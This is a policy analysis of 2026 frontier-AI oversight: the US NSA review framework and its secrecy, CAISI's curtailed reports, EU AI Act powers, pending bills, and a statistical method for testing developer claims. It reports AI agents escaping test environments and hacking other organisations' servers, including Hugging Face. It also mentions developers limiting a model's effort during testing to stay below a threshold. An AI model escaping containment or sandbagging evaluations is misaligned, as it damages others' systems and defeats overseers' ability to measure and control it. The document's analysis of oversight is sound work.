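President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. A model above a threshold on the classified tests is a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify the threshold.

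The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or deciding which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reads it as both. The director must consult several other officials. The order does not include NIST or its testing centre among them, though NIST has a say in designing the wider system.

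Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

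Developers can decline to take part, but the NSA can still test any model it can obtain and designate it as covered without the developer's consent. In that sense, Breaking Defense (2026) was right to report that there was "no opting-out of the NSA oversight". However, the order does not let the agency demand an unreleased model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but stressed how much government machinery it creates.

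Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or other permission for releasing a model. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

### Export controls and the licensing argument

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate power to control AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive, and within ninety minutes Anthropic had suspended public access worldwide to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the framework, alleges that the bureau had never used its export-control authority to control access to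 an AI model. The government first let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to the complaint, OpenAI also agreed privately in late June to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, makes a similar argument. Section 3(c) stops officials from treating section 3 as a licensing law, but its wording still gives the argument some support because it does not limit officials' powers under export control law. A developer thinking of refusing a review has to consider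 that the government might use those powers to shut down its model.

The comparison with licensing has limits. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the complaint describes only one such directive. Most companies can still release a model without permission. But for a few leading developers, the system may be harder to deal with than ordinary licensing, because a licensing authority usually publishes its criteria and lets applicants appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's approach in June as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

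### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. Republican Senator Ted Budd responded on 26 June with a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings helped other researchers and had warned businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models.

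CAISI published more evaluations in July. One assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only on 16 June, according to NIST. A joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 followed later that month. But ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The most likely explanation is that the June instruction applied mainly to US models, or that officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. The instruction's terms are not public, so this is an inference. If it is right, the halt cut off little that the public had been getting, because CAISI's recent evaluations were all of Chinese models. But it ended any prospect that the May agreements would soon lead to public reports on US models.

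The reports on Chinese models also became narrower. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites press reports that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish such findings "as appropriate". The risk of helping hackers cannot explain this omission, because hackers have no use for a count of how often a model repeats party talking points.

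The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. By then, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). As in the Astin affair, the government could change the testers' leadership and restrict their publications without disputing any of their results.

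### A framework that only companies can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not describe it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

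Officials briefed selected companies the next day, and people familiar with the meetings described them to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they planned to release.

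Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the framework excludes open-weight models, though officials told companies they might add them later. The exclusion is a large gap in a system of pre-release review. A company can withdraw a closed model if testers find a danger after release, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later it had 132 pages of records from the White House science office, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

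On 30 October the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the government withheld.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for refusal |
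|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The government's use of the national security exemption is surprising because the exemption covers properly classified information, and in August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or it may contain details of the classified threshold. But the government also said it could not release even one paragraph separately. The only record it identified on the programme's legal basis was the draft order, from nine days before Trump signed the final version. As of 6 November,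 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### The case for secrecy

According to Mitchell, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The national security argument is strongest for the test tasks. A realistic hacking test can contain methods that would help an attacker, and publishing the tasks would risk them ending up in models' training data. Keeping the threshold secret has some value too. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model, or limit its effort during testing, so that it scored just below the threshold.

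These arguments do not apply equally to everything the government has withheld. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could also publish results while keeping the tests secret. UK AISI keeps its simulated networks private but publishes models' scores on them, and NIST does the same with face recognition. If a score revealed a danger that software makers had not yet dealt with, the government could delay publication until they had.

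Publishing the names of trusted partners is harder to justify. The government says it draws them from companies' confidential customer lists, and attackers could use them to learn where to look for a powerful model. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners.

### Errors and favouritism

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a classified test. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at 60 correct answers on 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves 65% of such tasks on average would fall below the threshold by chance about one time in eight, and one that solves 55% would reach it nearly one time in five. Faulty tasks could cause larger errors, and a developer might not see the NSA's tasks or even its own model's score. The order lets officials decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, "as appropriate".

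The framework's classification also affects independent safety researchers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and METR published long reports on the incident within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this problem cannot tell whether the government's review checks for such breakouts, so they may duplicate federal tests or leave a gap that they wrongly think the government has covered.

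Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Trusted partners can use a new model to find flaws in their own software before competitors get access, and rejected applicants do not know the criteria. The three developers that commented on the draft framework compete with companies that never saw it. Nobody has shown that officials favoured anyone, but any evidence would probably stay hidden.

According to Semafor, the secrecy may also keep companies left out of the briefings from volunteering, because they know too little about the process. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Criticism has come from both parties in Congress and from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

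### Independent assessors with security clearance

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing the tests. The paper objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are independently run but work mainly for the government, and include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

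The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. DARPA uses similar organisations to test quantum computing companies. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes that the NSA had missed. But they depend heavily on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of developers. The public would also have to take their conclusions on trust unless the government let them publish at least a summary.

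The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Publishing them would take little effort and would not reveal any test tasks. A company could then see whether it qualified and, if the government rejected it, ask why. This would address much of the concern about favouritism.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

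The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the developer is following the rules, or to investigate a "systemic risk", one that could cause serious harm across the EU. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market.

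A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The same penalty applies to a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could therefore test a safety claim by asking a developer what share of harmful actions its monitoring catches, then having experts check the answer. If a developer's reply to the Commission included a true but misleading statement, such as Anthropic's public figure for how much AI had sped up its research, the rule could cover that too.

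The EU's criteria for choosing models are public, unlike those under the US order. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also draws this contrast. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The rule is easy to apply, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, especially as training methods improve. The NSA's tests measure a dangerous ability directly, but nobody outside government can check how well they do so.

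The Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, and officials must protect trade secrets. The public might therefore learn as little from a European evaluation as from an American one. But the developer has more protection than in the US, because the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the penalty. An appeal would force the Commission to defend its evidence before judges.

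### The research exemption

The first major use of these powers may concern tests that went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

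The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the law does not cover such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, so that developers can experiment without following rules meant for products. The exclusion seems to apply if a model was still under development when it broke into another company's servers.

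The Commission has at least two possible answers. One is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents were acting on the real internet. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these companies say their agents reached real targets by accident. The better answer may be Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "the development", sale or use of those models. That argument is strongest if the model was already on sale in the EU when the incident happened.

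The timing may cause another dispute. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines on developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, so the Commission could still argue that they broke the rules, but a fine for conduct before it had the power to impose fines would probably face a challenge in court.

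An investigation could also discourage other companies from admitting to similar incidents. The Act reduces this risk by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so failing to report one could be an offence. But if the courts accept a broad research exemption, that duty might not cover incidents during development, and the Commission would again depend on companies to report them voluntarily.

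### Access before and after release

| | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The NSA and other agencies | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| When testing takes place | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Usually after the model is on the market |
| Whether a developer may refuse | Yes, although the government has other powers over its models | Only at the risk of a fine or of losing access to the EU market |
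| Who sees the result | The government, which may share it | The Commission, which may publish it |
| How a developer can object | No right of appeal under the order | A reply to the Commission, then the Court of Justice |

A voluntary system can give testers earlier access, before a dangerous model reaches the public, but companies can change their minds. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute later received a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but it could only ask for access.

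The Commission can demand a test without permission, but by the time it can normally do so, the model may have millions of users. Its powers are least certain over models that developers use only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The US order lets developers submit unreleased models but does not require them to. Bills in Congress would create stronger powers, but none has become law.

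## Proposals for a public programme to test AI developers' claims

Nobody seems to have proposed a version of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) for AI. Researchers, an AI company's chief executive and several members of Congress have proposed parts of one, including publicly funded tests, a much larger testing centre and powers to block a release. The comparison with QBI is therefore new, and their proposers might not accept it.

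### Commissioned tests and a larger testing centre

*Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, by Krier and Wang, sets out the most detailed plan for publicly funded tests. They propose a US government office called TELOS (Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science), perhaps inside NIST, that would pay outside experts to build and run benchmarks. About 10 programme managers would help choose five national priorities, and the office would host a public leaderboard for each test. A 12-month pilot would cost $50 million, made up of $5 million for each test and $25 million for staff, workshops and expert advice.

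TELOS is meant more to steer research than to check claims. In one of its tests, models might predict from early data whether a drug will succeed in its final clinical trials. The leaderboard could still refute a company's claim to have the best model at this. But Krier and Wang would count rising scores as a success, so developers would have good reason to train for the test.

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, sent the White House a similar idea. The foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* recommends a federal hub that would maintain a set of important benchmarks and publish regular reports on what AI can do. The government would also support outside benchmark organisations the way DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund research. The foundation did not estimate the cost. As a benchmark developer, it would be an obvious candidate for the funding.

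The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Krier and Wang's essay, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. It had earlier suggested a staff of 184. CAISI would place some staff inside AI companies and organise a group of outside evaluators. The institute is mainly concerned with the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, but a centre of that size could test many other claims.

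The institute also describes a contest that is closer to attempted refutation. Each team would get a small computing cluster and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement undetected or proved that another team had broken one. The contest is about verifying how companies use their computing power, not what their models can do, but a claim-testing programme could borrow the idea by paying anyone who refutes a developer's claim under agreed rules. A 2010 law already lets the heads of federal agencies run prize competitions.

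In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor proposes a public set of CAISI tests alongside the classified ones. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, would start with biodefence, child safety and tracing the origin of synthetic material. The published results would include how much about a system remained unmeasured, which developers rarely publicise.

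Taylor contrasts this with a plan from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. The plan is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. Companies would volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. Industry fees would spare taxpayers the cost, but a company that expected to fail could withhold its model.

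### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give testing legal force. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
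| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would include civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office.

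The bills disagree most about whether private organisations or the government should do the testing. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who helped devise the model of licensed private testers, defends it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that adequate tests for the most powerful models don't exist yet, and that a market for testing would attract the money and talent to invent them. Fatima Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry that somebody first has to build. Hadfield gives a good reason to involve outside experts, but the government could commission tests from them, as TELOS would, without creating an industry.

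The draft that became an earlier version of FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That earlier version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, which would give testers written claims to check. Otherwise, these bills address dangerous models and would do little about a company that exaggerated a harmless ability.

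A 2025 bill comes closest to attempted refutation. It would have set up a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy, whose testers would have attacked models with techniques at least as good as those they expected from real attackers and used blind evaluations where feasible. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the fine for refusing to take part at no less than $1 million a day.

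Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continues, models will handle tasks about six times as long by the time routine testing begins.

### How a test of one claim could work

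Suppose a developer claims that its agent completes day-long software tasks 80% of the time. No agency has adopted the following procedure, which illustrates one way to test that claim.

The testers and the developer first agree on what the claim means. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns policymakers that the way people interpret and market benchmark results can mislead as much as a bad benchmark. An agreed version might read, "Version 4.1 of the agent, on its first attempt and without human help, completes at least 80% of software tasks that take an experienced engineer between six and ten hours." If the developer insists on a narrower claim than the one in its advertising, the testers publish both.

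The testers also need a set of tasks of the kind the claim covers. Twenty companies and open-source projects could each supply tasks that their engineers had recently finished but not yet published. Three other engineers would do each task, and the testers would keep it if the median time was between six and ten hours. The developer could object to a type of task until the testers drew the final sample at random.

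Both sides agree on a fixed computing budget, for example $300 and 24 hours per task. It should be close to what an ordinary customer would spend, because an agent with a much larger budget would effectively be a different product. Nobody may help the agent once it has started. It can download standard software packages but cannot visit other websites, and reviewers check its transcripts for cheating.

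The developer then gets 30 practice tasks from the same source. It can use them to tune its own prompts and agent software before submitting a frozen version. This would answer critics' complaint about CAISI's simple agent program.

Automatic tests alone can accept bad code, so two engineers also review each solution without knowing whether a person or the agent wrote it. The engineers who timed the tasks have already written the human solutions. If the reviewers reject most of the human solutions to a task, the task or the marking is probably at fault. A panel that has not seen the agent's results decides which tasks to drop.

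Before the test, the testers announce what score would refute the claim. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if the true rate is 80%, and want a 90% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is only 70%. The number of tasks they need is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 1.282 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 155.1

which they round up to 156. The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard errors that cut off 5% and 10% of a normal distribution at one end. The claim fails if the agent completes 116 tasks or fewer, about 74%. This is a one-sided test, because a score far above 80% would not count against the developer. A two-sided test would need 189 tasks.

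An agent with a true rate of 75% would still pass slightly more than half the time. Telling 80% from 75% with the same reliability takes 589 tasks. The formula also assumes the tasks are independent, which is doubtful if several come from one project. With *m* tasks per project and a correlation of *r* between their results, the testers should multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Four tasks per project and a correlation of 0.2 would raise the sample from 156 tasks to about 250.

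A programme that tested 20 developers whose true rates were all exactly 80% would wrongly reject about one of their claims. The rules could therefore allow one retest on new tasks and treat a claim as refuted only if it failed both tests. This would cut the chance of wrongly rejecting any one claim to about one in 400, but the chance of catching a 70% agent would fall from 90% to 81%.

The testers commit beforehand to publishing the result, whatever it is. The developer gets two weeks to write a reply, which appears alongside the result. The developer can correct factual mistakes but cannot delay publication. The testers also publish the tasks so that outsiders can look for faults in them.

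NIST has done some of the groundwork for tests like this. Its report AI 800-3 covers the statistics of AI evaluation, and its draft SP 2400-801 covers uplift, meaning how much better people do something with a model's help. The procedure above could not test a claim that an agent makes engineers twice as fast, because that would require a comparison group of engineers working without the agent, much as the battery test needed untreated batteries.

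### How far the comparison with QBI holds

Unlike DARPA, AI testers can usually run the finished product. They may not need the developer's cooperation, because anyone can buy access to a model that is on sale. Testing claims about safety, or about models used only inside a company, is closer to DARPA's problem because the company controls the evidence.

AI testers can also check their own test in a way that DARPA cannot. They could include, under a disguised name, an older agent that they know succeeds about 70% of the time. If the agent keeps passing, the test is too easy or the marking too generous.

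QBI's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its three stages add up to about four and a half years, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. A test of an AI claim has to produce a result within weeks. Most of the work is in preparing and timing the tasks, so a permanent programme could keep a stock of them ready.

DARPA also has financial leverage over quantum companies that an AI programme would lack. It offers up to $300 million in QBI's last stage, which matters to a start-up that does not yet have a useful product. Krier and Wang note that training a frontier model costs billions, so a few million dollars would not persuade its developer to risk an embarrassing result.

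Government purchasing might encourage developers to submit their systems for testing. Taylor suggests that federal agencies should buy AI systems only if they come with evidence from the public tests. NIST has validated encryption products for federal buyers under a standard called FIPS 140 since 1995, and Taylor credits this with creating the market for trustworthy ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a similar plan for the Defense Department, including adversarial tests before it deploys a system. Purchasing rules would work best on companies that want government contracts. For other companies, the programme would need a legal power to test or would have to limit itself to products on public sale.

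### Cost and scarce staff

The Institute for Progress and the FRONTIER draft propose annual budgets for the testing centre of eight to ten times its present $10 million. If timing, writing and checking took 40 hours per task, the 156 tasks in the 80% test would need 6,240 hours of skilled work. Krier and Wang report that one benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 hours and nearly $1 million in labour. At the same rate, the tasks for the 80% test would cost about $2.1 million. That is within Krier and Wang's figure of $5 million per test, but a programme on this scale could check only a handful of claims a year. It would have to concentrate on claims that many customers or officials rely on, and publish its rule for choosing them.

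Funding alone may not attract the staff. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers at least five times as much. The Federation proposes a federally funded laboratory outside the civil service's hiring rules. A small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a large one, the Federation points to an existing institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

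A shortage of testers can also weaken a law that requires testing. Under OpenAI's proposals, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish testing it by a deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test models on time.

### Capture by the industry

Testers need developers' knowledge, which gives developers a way to shape the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. Companies also try to shape the law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

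Khan proposes using the ordinary procedure for binding federal rules, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, takes comments from anyone and gives its reasons. The July version of FRONTIER also required yearly reports from Congress's audit office on whether the private testers remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Both would help, but a report on independence cannot show whether a test was too easy. Running the test on a disguised weak model could show this, as could having outsiders repeat the test.

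### National promotion

The Federation's proposed laboratory would both evaluate AI models and support American exports, so it would have the same conflict of interest as the Commerce Department over American and Chinese models. Krier and Wang also present TELOS as a way to strengthen American leadership.

The simplest remedy would be to separate the two jobs. If that is politically impossible, the programme could at least use the same published rule to select American and foreign claims, and let another country's institute repeat some of its tests. Fixing the publication date in advance would make it harder for officials to quietly hold back an unwelcome result. A minister could still close the programme, but these measures would make the reason more obvious.

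### Tests that become training targets

Developers improve their models on whatever a well-known benchmark measures. Krier and Wang give the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems launched in 2024. No model scored above 2% at launch, but a few months later the best score was 25%. In TELOS, benchmarks are meant to drive this improvement, but a programme that tests claims would have to use each set of tasks once and then pay for a new one.

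Taylor rejects the idea that publishing tests helps people evade them. He points out that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust them partly because experts could examine them openly. But a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because its key is secret, and a test's tasks, like the key, must stay secret until the test is over. The programme should therefore publish its rules and marking scheme before the test and the tasks afterwards.
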